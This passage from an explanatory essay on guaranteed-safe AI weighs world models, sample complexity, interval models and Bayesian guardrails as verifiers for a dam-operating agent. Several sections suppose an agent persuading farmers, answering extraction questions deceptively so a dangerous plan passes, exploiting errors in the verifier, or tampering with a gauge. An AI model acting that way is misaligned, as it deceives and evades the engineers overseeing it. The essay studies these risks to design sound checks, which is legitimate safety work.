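| Reservoir with 10 states and 4 actions | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| System with 10,000 states and 4 actions | 4 million | 40 billion |

For a one-year certificate, each run lasts a year. An error of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the dam's risk limit, and making the error ten times smaller would multiply every figure by 100. The engineers could reach 10,000 states just by adding farmers' demand, soil wetness and gate-motor temperature, with ten values each.

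These figures are worst cases. In the world used for the proof, a run passes through one unknown room once, but a real reservoir returns to the same levels many times a year, so each run gives more information. The figures are a better guide to how the amount of testing needed grows with the number of states than to how much a particular dam would need.

The smaller amount of testing is for finding one good policy, but the verifier has to judge any policy, even though the safety specification already fixes the goal as avoiding overflow. In the reservoir's 36 rows, different policies have different risk functions, so each new policy can require another average from the same row, much as a new goal does.

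### Cheaper if someone can write the list

Preparing for many goals takes far fewer runs if people can list the goals beforehand. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that preparing for $M$ listed goals takes only about $\log M$ times as many runs as preparing for one. For a million goals, that is about 14 times as many. The system with 10,000 states would need roughly 55 million runs instead of 40 billion. The number of runs rises by the full factor of $S$ only when the list has around $e^S$ goals, which is about 22,000 for the reservoir and about $10^{4343}$ for the larger system.

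The learner doesn't have to see the list of goals while exploring. Ridel and Cohen's method works for goals from a limited class fixed in advance, though it has a start-up requirement that Chen and Zhang's method avoids. The agent may later choose freely from the list. But if it searches the finished model for attractive errors and then proposes a goal that isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't cover that goal.

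Listing policies instead of goals probably wouldn't help. With four actions and $S$ states, there are $4^S$ deterministic policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about $1.4S$. If the same arithmetic applies, covering every policy requires as much testing as preparing for any goal.

Structure can also reduce the testing required. According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), the extra testing for questions not yet known is unnecessary in linear Markov decision processes, where known features of each situation and action determine the transition probabilities through a linear formula. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward-free exploration to kernel-based models, which use similarities between situations instead of a separate entry for each one. The engineers would have to justify assuming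 such a structure for the actions the agent might take, including untried ones.

### What the explorer is allowed to do

The basic results assume a fixed, finite list of states and actions. If farmers' demand isn't on the list, more runs won't add it. If the agent gains the ability to send messages, the engineers have to explore a larger set of states and actions. The results also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same between exploration and use.

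Every run ends after $H$ steps, and the next one starts over. A computer game can restart like this, but engineers can't put a flooded valley back as it was or make farmers forget last year's water shortage.

The explorer must also be free to try every action in every state it can reach with reasonable probability. At the dam, that includes repeatedly closing the gates at level 9. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) reports that exploring safely takes almost no more runs than exploring without safety limits. But a safe explorer still has to start with some knowledge of what is safe, and the engineers lack that knowledge for actions that haven't been tried.

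### Thirty thousand clean tests

Engineers could instead wait for a new type of question and test the model on that. Suppose the model gives a wrong verdict on a proportion $p$ of such questions. The chance that $n$ independent tests find no failure is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean tests, the engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The upper limit is the solution of

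$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number rises to about 47,000. If the engineers change the model to fix the failure, they should, strictly, start again, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

A good model can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. A model is likely to pass only if it is much safer than the certificate requires.

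Each type of question needs its own tests unless the engineers can justify using evidence from another type. Testing all 36 combinations of level and setting separately, at one test a day, would take nearly 3,000 years. It would take about as long to test a single policy against the dam's limit of one overflow in a thousand years.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the questions the agent will ask. Thirty days of one wet spell don't count as 30 independent tests, and a random sample of plans doesn't resemble the plans an agent picks by searching the model.

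### Renewing the certificate as questions arrive

A one-off certificate has to cover every type of question before the agent starts work. With a renewable certificate, the engineers certify the types they have tested and add others as they arise. Each type needs as much testing as it would under a one-off certificate, but the engineers don't have to test types that never come up.

Exploring everything first can still require less data in the long run. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes reward-free exploration as an investment spread over later tasks. It requires about $S$ times as much data as learning one goal, so it breaks even after about $S$ goals if the alternative is to learn each from scratch. That is ten goals for the reservoir and 10,000 for the larger system.

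Renewal works only if validation keeps pace with the agent. If $\lambda$ new types of question arrive each month, each needs $n$ tests, and the engineers can carry out $C$ tests a month, they need

$$\lambda n \le C.$$

A team that can run 100,000 tests a month can certify three new types of question at 30,000 tests each, with 10,000 tests left over. If five new types arrive every month, about 20 will be waiting after a year. The team must then make the agent wait, accept weaker evidence or let the agent act on untested predictions. It also needs monitoring to detect new types of question.

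The other condition is that the tests cause no harm. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests, so a run with no failures is evidence that the rate is lower. But if every failure causes a flood, the engineers would probably have to cause one to discover that the rate was too high. A team testing software can often run it in an isolated copy, restore the copy after each failure and do thousands of tests in a day. At the dam, 30,000 tests at one a day would take 82 years for one type of question.

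*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes building renewal into the agent's learning. The proposal is a research agenda, not a working system. Its verifier would keep updating its estimate of how reliable the model is. When the safety margin became too small, the verifier could request more data or reject a risky change of policy. In the paper's example, a warehouse delivery robot trained in the main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe. But the model had no training data on the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark that route as uncertified.

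The example also shows why harmless tests are hard to design. The warehouse could test the shortcut at night, when no forklifts are running, but only daytime tests would show whether the robot avoids forklifts, and those might cause a collision.

### Change control plans for medical software

Makers of medical software already use a form of renewed validation. They normally need a regulator's permission before making a significant change to an authorised device. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for several future changes at once. The US Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

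In its current guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. The December 2024 version stated that plans could cover changes the software makes to itself automatically as well as changes made by people.

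Regulators from several countries have since agreed on common principles through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Under its non-binding *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026), every change must stay within the device's original intended use. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a model on newer data to cover more of the existing patient population. The manufacturer sets numerical acceptance criteria in advance and doesn't release a change that fails them. Revising the plan itself will usually require new authorisation.

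The reservoir engineers could write a similar plan, in which they might update the table with each year's records, or add fully open gates at level 3 after a stated number of successful trials. The plan couldn't include a message to the farmers if nobody had thought of one, and such a message might fall outside the original intended use.

Regulators are still deciding how to handle more open-ended systems. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* responded to an FDA discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The framework under discussion takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

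Change control plans can meet the pace condition because manufacturers can hold back a change until it passes its tests. A gatekeeper at the dam could likewise hold back each new type of action until the engineers had tested it. The agent could then discover new policies much faster than it could use them.

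## If an agent is capable enough to be dangerous, must an adequate model exist?

Engineers may doubt that anyone could build an adequate model of a river basin full of farmers if one new type of question can take 82 years to test. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a more general objection, that the world may be too complex or chaotic for an accurate model to be possible even in principle. Part of their answer is that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system escapes human control by very reliably carrying out complicated plans, which it could hardly do if its actions had unpredictable effects. They argue that if AI systems can be that dangerous, then "it is possible to create sufficiently accurate world models".

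We can call this the argument from competence. Suppose the engineers at the dam fear that the agent will fill the reservoir by persuading farmers to delay irrigation. The agent can rely on this plan only if farmers respond to messages in a predictable pattern, and a model could include that pattern.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two other replies. The first is that a model can include a measure of its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. The second is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and using a model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some strategies assume much less than others. Engineers who fit a steel stop to keep a gate from opening fully have to make an assumption about steel, but certifying the agent's messages requires assumptions about everyone who might read them.

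### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The nearest thing to a proof of the argument comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They show that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, anyone can work out the approximate transition probabilities of its world from its choices alone. The theorem makes these assumptions about the world:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
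- The agent always sees the full state.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The goals consist of simple targets, such as "open the gates now", "be at level 6 tomorrow" or "reach level 5 eventually". A goal can be a sequence of targets, and the number of targets is its depth. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Because this standard is relative, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ needs to succeed only 0.9% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 1% of the time.

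If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The engineers get the estimate by making the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose they want to know how likely the water is to rise from level 6 to level 7 overnight with the gates closed. They tell the agent that it will have to keep the gates closed on 25 nights that start at level 6. If its first action is to close the gates, its goal is for the water to rise to level 7 on at most $k$ of those nights. If its first action is to open them, its goal is for that to happen on more than $k$ nights. The first action only shows which goal the agent has chosen.

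The engineers then raise $k$ from 0 and note when the agent's first action changes. If the true probability is 40%, there is a 42% chance of at most 9 rises and a 59% chance of at most 10. A perfect agent therefore switches at $k = 10$, which gives the correct estimate of 10/25, or 40%. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must switch at the same point, because at both $k = 9$ and $k = 10$ the worse option is less than three quarters as likely to succeed as the better one.

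Each attempt requires two targets, one for getting to level 6 with the gates closed and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. The reservoir's table has 400 transition probabilities, so trying all 26 values of $k$ for each takes 10,400 questions, or about 2,000 if the engineers find each switch by repeatedly halving the range. The agent only has to state its first action, so asking the questions doesn't risk a flood.

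The answers also cover what happens when the agent acts, which could not be learned from the dam's log. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that the recovered probabilities are approximately interventional, provided that an action the agent chooses has nearly the same effect as the same action imposed from outside.

For depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem gives these limits:

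| True probability | Largest error | Error as a multiple of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |

Deeper goals make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of $\delta = 0.9$ on goals of depth 451 reveals as much as one with $\delta = 0.1$ on goals of depth 51.

### Agents that only look one step ahead

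Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next step. The choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. To keep the water below level 7 tomorrow, for example, the agent only has to know which gate setting gives the best chance, and that setting may be best whether the chance is 5% or 95%. If every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

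This limits the argument from competence, because an agent doesn't need a long plan to do harm. It could flood a village below the dam knowing only that fully open gates release the most water.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount of data, and compared the probabilities recovered from the agents' choices with the true ones. The average error ranged from 0.031 to 0.171, and was highest for agents with the least data and goals of depth 10.

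Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate on the questions asked.

Asking about deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and was still 0.031 at depth 600. For those trained on 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155. Asking about deeper goals can't recover what an agent hasn't learned. These agents also planned with an explicit model, which the extraction method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can extract a model from an agent that has one, while the claim that other capable agents must have one depends on the proof.

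### Agents that cope with changed circumstances

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had earlier connected models with a different kind of competence, the ability to decide well after someone changes the environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The paper proves that an agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. For agents close to perfect, the errors in that model grow in proportion to how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones.

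Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden factors, one of which influenced the other. Even when an agent's decisions could fall short of the best by up to 30% of the difference in value between its two options, they could infer the correct direction of influence from its choices about 90% of the time.

The theorem would suit a flood-forecasting agent better than one that operates gates, because it assumes the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that determines success. The proof also requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, and an imperfect agent's choices may not reveal weak causal links.

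### What the agent knows and what the engineers know

In both theorems, the agent has the knowledge. If it has learned from thousands of exchanges how farmers respond to its messages, a good model of the farmers is possible, but the engineers may have neither those exchanges nor the time to study them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that AI systems already make predictions in domains that people can't yet model. The argument from competence shows at most that an adequate model could exist, whereas a certificate requires one that the engineers have and can justify trusting.

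The engineers' model also has to cover more than the agent's. The agent only needs to predict whether its plans will achieve its goals, so it can limit those plans to the parts of the world it models well and ignore side effects. The verifier has to judge whatever plan it receives, including effects that don't matter to the agent's goals. For example, an agent with the goal of saving water may predict the farmers' demand perfectly without modeling the state of the gate motors at all.

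Agents can be reliable without predicting much. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it keeps correcting the temperature. A dam agent that reads the water level every morning can do something similar. The theorem still applies because its either-or goals make the agent commit to one option before it sees what happens. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is good only at goals it can reach by trial and correction, but such an agent could still be dangerous.

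On the other hand, an agent's competence can make outcomes easier to predict. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict the moves. Likewise, if engineers know that a competent agent is aiming to fill the reservoir, they can predict that the reservoir will end up full, without modelling the farmers. That would make an adequate model much simpler, but the engineers would have to know the agent's goal, and the gatekeeper proposal was meant to work even when the agent is a black box.

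The general result weakens further when the agent can't see the whole world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to such agents, and to agents that randomise, provided the failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The extension also requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may know nothing about the world behind its observations. For example, if a broken gauge always shows level 5, an agent can always achieve the goal "make the gauge show level 5" without knowing anything about the river.

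### Rare events

Safety often depends on rare events, which the theorem constrains least. In the procedure with 25 attempts, a perfect agent prefers "no overflows" to "at least one overflow" whenever the chance per attempt is below about 2.7%, so the procedure records the chance as zero. If the true chance is 0.1% a day, the extracted model shows no risk, but the dam has a 31% chance of overflowing within a year.

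For a probability of 0.001, the theorem limits the error to the size of the probability itself only if goals have a depth of about 2,200 or more. The dam's limit of one overflow in a thousand years is about 2.7 in a million per day, which would require a depth of about 800,000. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not have to learn about low-probability transitions.

This is because what an agent must know depends on the tasks it has to do well. Nayebi shows this with simple bets. At even odds, an agent should bet against the dam overflowing this year if the risk is 0.1%, and also if it is 10%, so the engineers can't work out the risk from even a perfect record of such bets. They could instead let the agent choose between a prize if the dam overflows and a lottery for the same prize with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. But however many lotteries they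 offer, Nayebi's bound guarantees a typical error of at most 0.05 percentage points, half the dam's yearly limit, only if the agent's average failure rate is below about one in eight million.

The theorem also does not cover some of the worst events, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If an overflow destroys the dam, for example, no sequence of gate settings can restore the reservoir.

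### Agents that predict badly

The argument from competence applies to agents that plan well, but clumsy agents can also do harm. An agent that underestimates how fast water rises behind closed gates could cause a flood by mistake. Its failure wouldn't be evidence that the river is predictable, and may be evidence against it.

Dalrymple and colleagues can answer this with their first reply. If the engineers' model correctly marks a plan's effects as uncertain, the verifier will not approve the plan, even if the agent predicts those effects badly. This works only for effects that the model represents, which may not include the farmers' demand.

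An agent may also start out clumsy and become competent. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, so an agent will have to keep learning as it acts. It could cause accidents while it learns, and afterwards it may know things about the river and the farmers that the engineers' model still lacks.

### Could the agent's own model check the agent?

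Richens and colleagues suggest closing this gap by extracting the agent's model and using it for safety. The idea is attractive because the extracted model improves as the agent becomes more capable of long plans, which is also when the agent becomes more dangerous. If engineers repeated the extraction whenever the agent's abilities grew, the extracted model might keep pace with the agent.

But the engineers could extract only what they thought to ask about, because each question names a state, an action and a next state. If they ask about water levels and gate settings, the answers will cover only those, even if the agent also knows how much water the farmers are taking.

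The engineers would also have to trust that the agent pursues the goals in their questions as competently as its own, which the theorem assumes. An agent that wanted a dangerous plan approved could choose its answers to make the plan look safe. The engineers could check its answers for the combinations of level and setting that they know well, but the agent could answer those honestly and mislead them about the rest. To detect this, they would need another source of evidence about the untried actions, which would reduce their need for the agent's model.

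Even an honest agent would pass its mistakes on to the recovered model. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently with a false model, their method recovers that false model. A verifier that used the recovered model would repeat the agent's mistakes about which plans are safe. This is the worst case of the earlier problem with correlated errors, since the two models would share every error.

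The extracted model would be more useful for finding faults in the engineers' own model. Suppose the engineers ask how likely the water is to rise in July after a spring of small releases, and the agent's choices imply a much higher probability than their table does. They may not know that the farmers have changed their crops, but they know one of the two models is wrong and can investigate before approving another schedule. If the agent were trying to deceive them, however, its choices would match the table, and the comparison would not reveal the fault.

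## Can a cautious over-estimate of what may happen replace accuracy?

If the agent's choices imply a higher risk than the engineers' table does, the engineers don't have to find out which is right. They could use a model that allows for both figures, and approve a plan only if it is safe at the higher one. Such a model is a sound over-approximation if it allows for everything the real system can do. For example, a prediction that tomorrow's water level will be between 5 and 8 is vague, but it is sound if the level never leaves that range.

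### Right without being exact

Critics of the gatekeeper proposal object that a guarantee about a model is not a guarantee about the world. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can allow for many possible outcomes as long as it never excludes what really happens. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The prediction can be correct without being precise, and it is enough if the equipment is safe at any temperature below 50.

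A model of this kind has to represent ignorance differently from chance. If the engineers know that farmers irrigate in 80% of months, they can put that probability in the model. But if they have no idea what the farmers will do after reading a message from the agent, any single number would be a guess, so they should leave the probability unspecified.

In the earlier example, the monthly risk of an overflow rose from 3% to 9% when the farmers irrigated less often. If the engineers had assumed 11%, the risk in a month without irrigation, their estimate would have been high enough in both cases, and they wouldn't have had to predict what the farmers would do. They would only have needed to know that irrigation can't fall below zero, which is true whatever the agent writes to the farmers.

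A sound model would also defeat an optimiser that searches for plans whose risk the model underestimates, because there would be none to find.

### Worst-case value iteration, step by step

Models with the Markov property and a choice of actions, such as the reservoir's table, are called Markov decision processes. In an interval Markov decision process, each probability in the table has a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the worst case as a game against an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, who picks the most harmful probabilities within the limits.

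The verifier can calculate this worst case with a small change to its earlier rule. Let $\Gamma_{s,a}$ be the set of allowed probability distributions for level $s$ and setting $a$. The worst-case risk over $k$ days is then

$$h_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \max_{p \in \Gamma_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, h_{k-1}(s').$$

Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, explain how to find the maximum by sorting. For the risk of an overflow, the steps are:

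1. Set the risk over zero days to 1 at level 10 and to 0 at every other level.
2. For each level and setting, sort tomorrow's possible levels from the highest remaining risk to the lowest.
3. Give each of tomorrow's levels its minimum probability.
4. Give the probability that is left over to the riskiest level until it reaches its maximum, then to the next riskiest, and so on until the total is 1.
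5. Use these probabilities to average the remaining risks.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each further day of the certificate.

Suppose the water is at level 8 and the gates are closed:

| Tomorrow | Risk over the remaining days | Allowed probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 100% | 1% to 5% | 5% |
| Level 9 | 10% | 20% to 40% | 40% |
| Level 8 | 2% | 50% to 80% | 55% |

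The minimum probabilities add up to 71%, leaving 29 percentage points to assign. In the worst case, four go to overflow, 20 to level 9, and the last five to level 8, so the risk is $5\% + 40\% \times 10\% + 55\% \times 2\% = 10.1\%$. If the leftover probability went to the safest level first, the risk would be 4.6%.

This calculation is fast even for large tables. Mathiesen and colleagues tested their software on 35 models, some with tens of millions of transitions, and the largest took 30 seconds for 200 time steps on an ordinary graphics card. A certificate with no end date needs more care, because the calculated risk rises towards the true worst case with each repetition, so a verifier that stopped early would underestimate it. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles this by keeping both a lower and an upper value for every state.

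Wide enough intervals can also cover the error from treating all water levels within a band alike. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses intervals in this way to represent a continuous system by a finite number of states.

### What a wide interval costs

Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of an overflow on any day is between one in a million and one in 10,000. Over a year, the risk is between

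$$1-(1-0.000001)^{365} \approx 0.04\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.0001)^{365} \approx 3.6\%.$$

The verifier would have to refuse the plan even if the limit were 1%, ten times as lenient as the dam's. If the true daily chance of an overflow is one in a million, it would be refusing a plan whose real risk is far below the limit. To meet the 1% limit, the engineers would have to bring the upper end of the interval for that daily chance below about 2.8 in 100,000. By the earlier rule for clean tests, they would need about 300 years' worth of days without an overflow.

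Intervals can also exaggerate a risk by combining worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose the snow above the dam will melt in either the first or the second week of May. The chance that the water rises to level 9 in the first week is $x$, and the chance that it then overflows in the second is $50\% - x$, where $x$ is somewhere between 10% and 40%. The overall risk is the product of the two chances, which is largest when $x$ is 25%, at $25\% \times 25\% = 6.25\%$. But the sorting procedure treats each row separately, so it sets both chances to 40%, even though they must add up to 50%, and gets 16%.

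Suilen and colleagues call a set of probabilities rectangular if it allows a separate choice for each state, or for each state and action. Rectangular sets make the calculation easy but can't represent links between those choices. The resulting figure may be much too high, but it is never too low if each interval is sound.

Because the probabilities may change every day within their intervals, the intervals can also cover effects that the table leaves out. For example, they could allow for gate motors that overheat after a week of swings, even though the table doesn't include motor temperature. However, the interval in the row for fully open gates would then have to be very wide, because it would have to allow for a gate that is stuck shut.

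### Sets of probability distributions

Interval tables are a special case of imprecise probability, in which a set of distributions takes the place of a single one. The usual choice is a credal set, which is closed and convex, meaning roughly that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. A cautious decision-maker picks the action whose worst average result is best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{p \in K} \mathbb{E}_p[r(a)],$$

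where $K$ is the credal set and $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates this rule with a well-known puzzle about two urns. One contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other contains an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this preference, because if red is less likely than 50% in the unknown urn, black must be more likely than 50%. Suppose instead that the chance of red there could be anything from 40% to 60%. For either colour, a bet that pays 100 then has a worst-case expected value of 40, compared with 50 for the known urn.

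A credal set can also be completely uninformative about some actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that constrain the result of one recommended action in each state and allow any result from the others. The reservoir engineers could do the same by giving narrow intervals to the combinations they have tested and allowing every possible result for fully open gates at level 3. The worst case for that setting is an immediate overflow, so the verifier would reject it without anyone having to notice that the setting was new.

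Infra-Bayesian models, which Ammann mentions as one way to represent this kind of ignorance, extend credal sets. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), each element of such a model has a probabilistic part and an offset. The offset records what the agent could have expected in situations its observations have since ruled out. Without this record, an agent that replans for the worst case after each observation may abandon a plan that was best from the start.

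Engineers may not know the right credal set in advance. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers learners that must discover it by acting. Such a learner tries to do as well as the worst case under the right set, which doesn't require learning exactly how the world behaves within that set.

### Does the range contain the truth?

The guarantee holds only if the range includes what really happens, and nobody has tested whether it does for an untried action. Without assumptions, the records are consistent with any risk from 0% to 100% for such an action, so anyone who proposes a narrower range has to justify it.

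Engineers can look systematically for mistakes in a range of predicted outcomes. According to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), reachset-conformant models provide a systematic way to build over-approximations. A model is reachset conformant if the set of results it allows includes everything the real system can do from any allowed starting point and under any allowed inputs.

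Nobody can check this for every input, so engineers check it for recorded ones. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024), each test case consists of a robot's starting state, the inputs it received and the measurements that followed. The method searches for the model with the smallest predicted sets that still enclose all the measurements.

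A set fitted this tightly leaves little room for anything more extreme than the records. Suppose the engineers take the largest daily rise in $n$ days of records as their upper limit. If future days are like the recorded ones, the chance that at least one of the next $m$ days exceeds the limit is

$$\frac{m}{n+m},$$

because the largest rise of all is equally likely to fall on any of the $n+m$ days. With ten years of records and a one-year certificate, this is about 9%. With 100 days of trials, it is 78%. The engineers can add a safety margin, but the records don't tell them how large it should be for an action that nobody has tried.

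An optimising agent makes a gap in the range more dangerous. Suppose the intervals are sound for all but one of the agent's schedules. The verifier calculates a cautious risk of 3.6% for the others and a mistaken 0.04% for that one. An agent looking for schedules that will pass is then likely to find the one whose risk the model underestimates. Widening the other intervals would make that schedule look even safer by comparison.

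The strongest argument for a cautious over-estimate is that a limit is often easier to justify than an estimate. Engineers can be confident that a dam's gates won't release more water than fits through them and that farmers' water use won't fall below zero, even if they can't predict either quantity. These limits hold for new policies as well as old ones. Limits based on how people have usually behaved are much less reliable. If farmers have never left more than half their fields dry, that may be only because nobody persuaded them to. And a limit on how little water farmers take doesn't account for the extra water that arrives if an agent persuades the operators of an upstream dam to release theirs.

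### A committee of theories

Another way to be cautious is to consider several complete theories of the world and use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) discusses this approach. Suppose every theory fits the data and one is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can understate the risk if most of the theories predict no danger but the right one does. The highest prediction can't be lower than the true risk, because the right theory is one of those considered.

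Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the method uses Bayes' rule to weigh them. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the data turn this into a posterior probability. The method ranks the theories by their posteriors. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If $C_\alpha$ is the set of theories that remain, $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $x$ is the proposed action in its context, the result is

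$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in C_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau).$$

This holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof works because real-world data rarely count heavily against the true theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, so it stays above $\alpha$, which is enough to keep the theory in the set.

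The simplified dam with one gate shows how the bound works. Three models fitted its log exactly, so more data of the same kind would never favour one over another. If each has a prior of one third and $\delta$ is 5%, then $\alpha$ must be below 1.7%, and all three stay in the set:

| Setting | Average of the three models | Highest of the three | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 4.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
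| Always closed | 5.6% | 10.8% | 10.8% |

Suppose the limit is a 6% risk of overflow per day. A verifier that averaged the models would approve keeping the gate closed, although the true risk is 10.8%. The cautious verifier correctly rejects keeping it closed, but it also rejects opening it, which is safe. The gate has to be either open or closed, so the cautious verifier leaves no approved setting.

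Its figures are still much lower than the assumption-free upper bounds, which were 79.8% for opening and 23.8% for closing. The difference comes entirely from assuming that one of the three models is true. In general, the theorem applies only if the true theory has a prior above zero and is on a list the engineers can at least describe. If every theory on the list leaves out the farmers, the highest prediction can be too low. The engineers also don't know the prior of the true theory, so they can't be sure their $\alpha$ is small enough.

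Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version for data made up of independent samples from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true risk. But the theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, and it assumes that no two theories predict the same data, which isn't true of the three dam models.

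They tested both versions on a simulated choice among ten slot machines, any of which exploded if its payout was too high. The learner knew that one of 1,024 possible reward rules was true, and had up to 25 turns. Over 10,000 games, a very small $\alpha$ prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the learner earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories. A 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ to be below about one in 20,000, which is at the very cautious end. The excessive caution didn't come from a missing theory, because the true rule was among the candidates. The paper lists limiting this caution as the first of six open problems. Another is how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

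Unlike an average, the cautious set can let the verifier reject an agent's first attempt to tamper with a measurement. Suppose one theory predicts when a dam overflows and another predicts when the gauge records an overflow. Both fit the data equally well as long as the gauge works. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to stay in the set, so the verifier can reject the first attempt to tamper with the gauge if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

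### From bounding the truth to approximating a belief

Later work in the same line of research developed this idea into Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes using it as a guardrail that can block an action if harm is too probable, or plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. The guardrail can also reject a question if it assigns the premise an extremely low probability, because its estimates are unreliable in such cases. This would catch some of the agent's new questions, but not those that look ordinary because the model lacks a variable.

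Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, which is that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. They bound the probability of this by

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}},$$

where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes them at most 100 times as common, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure them.

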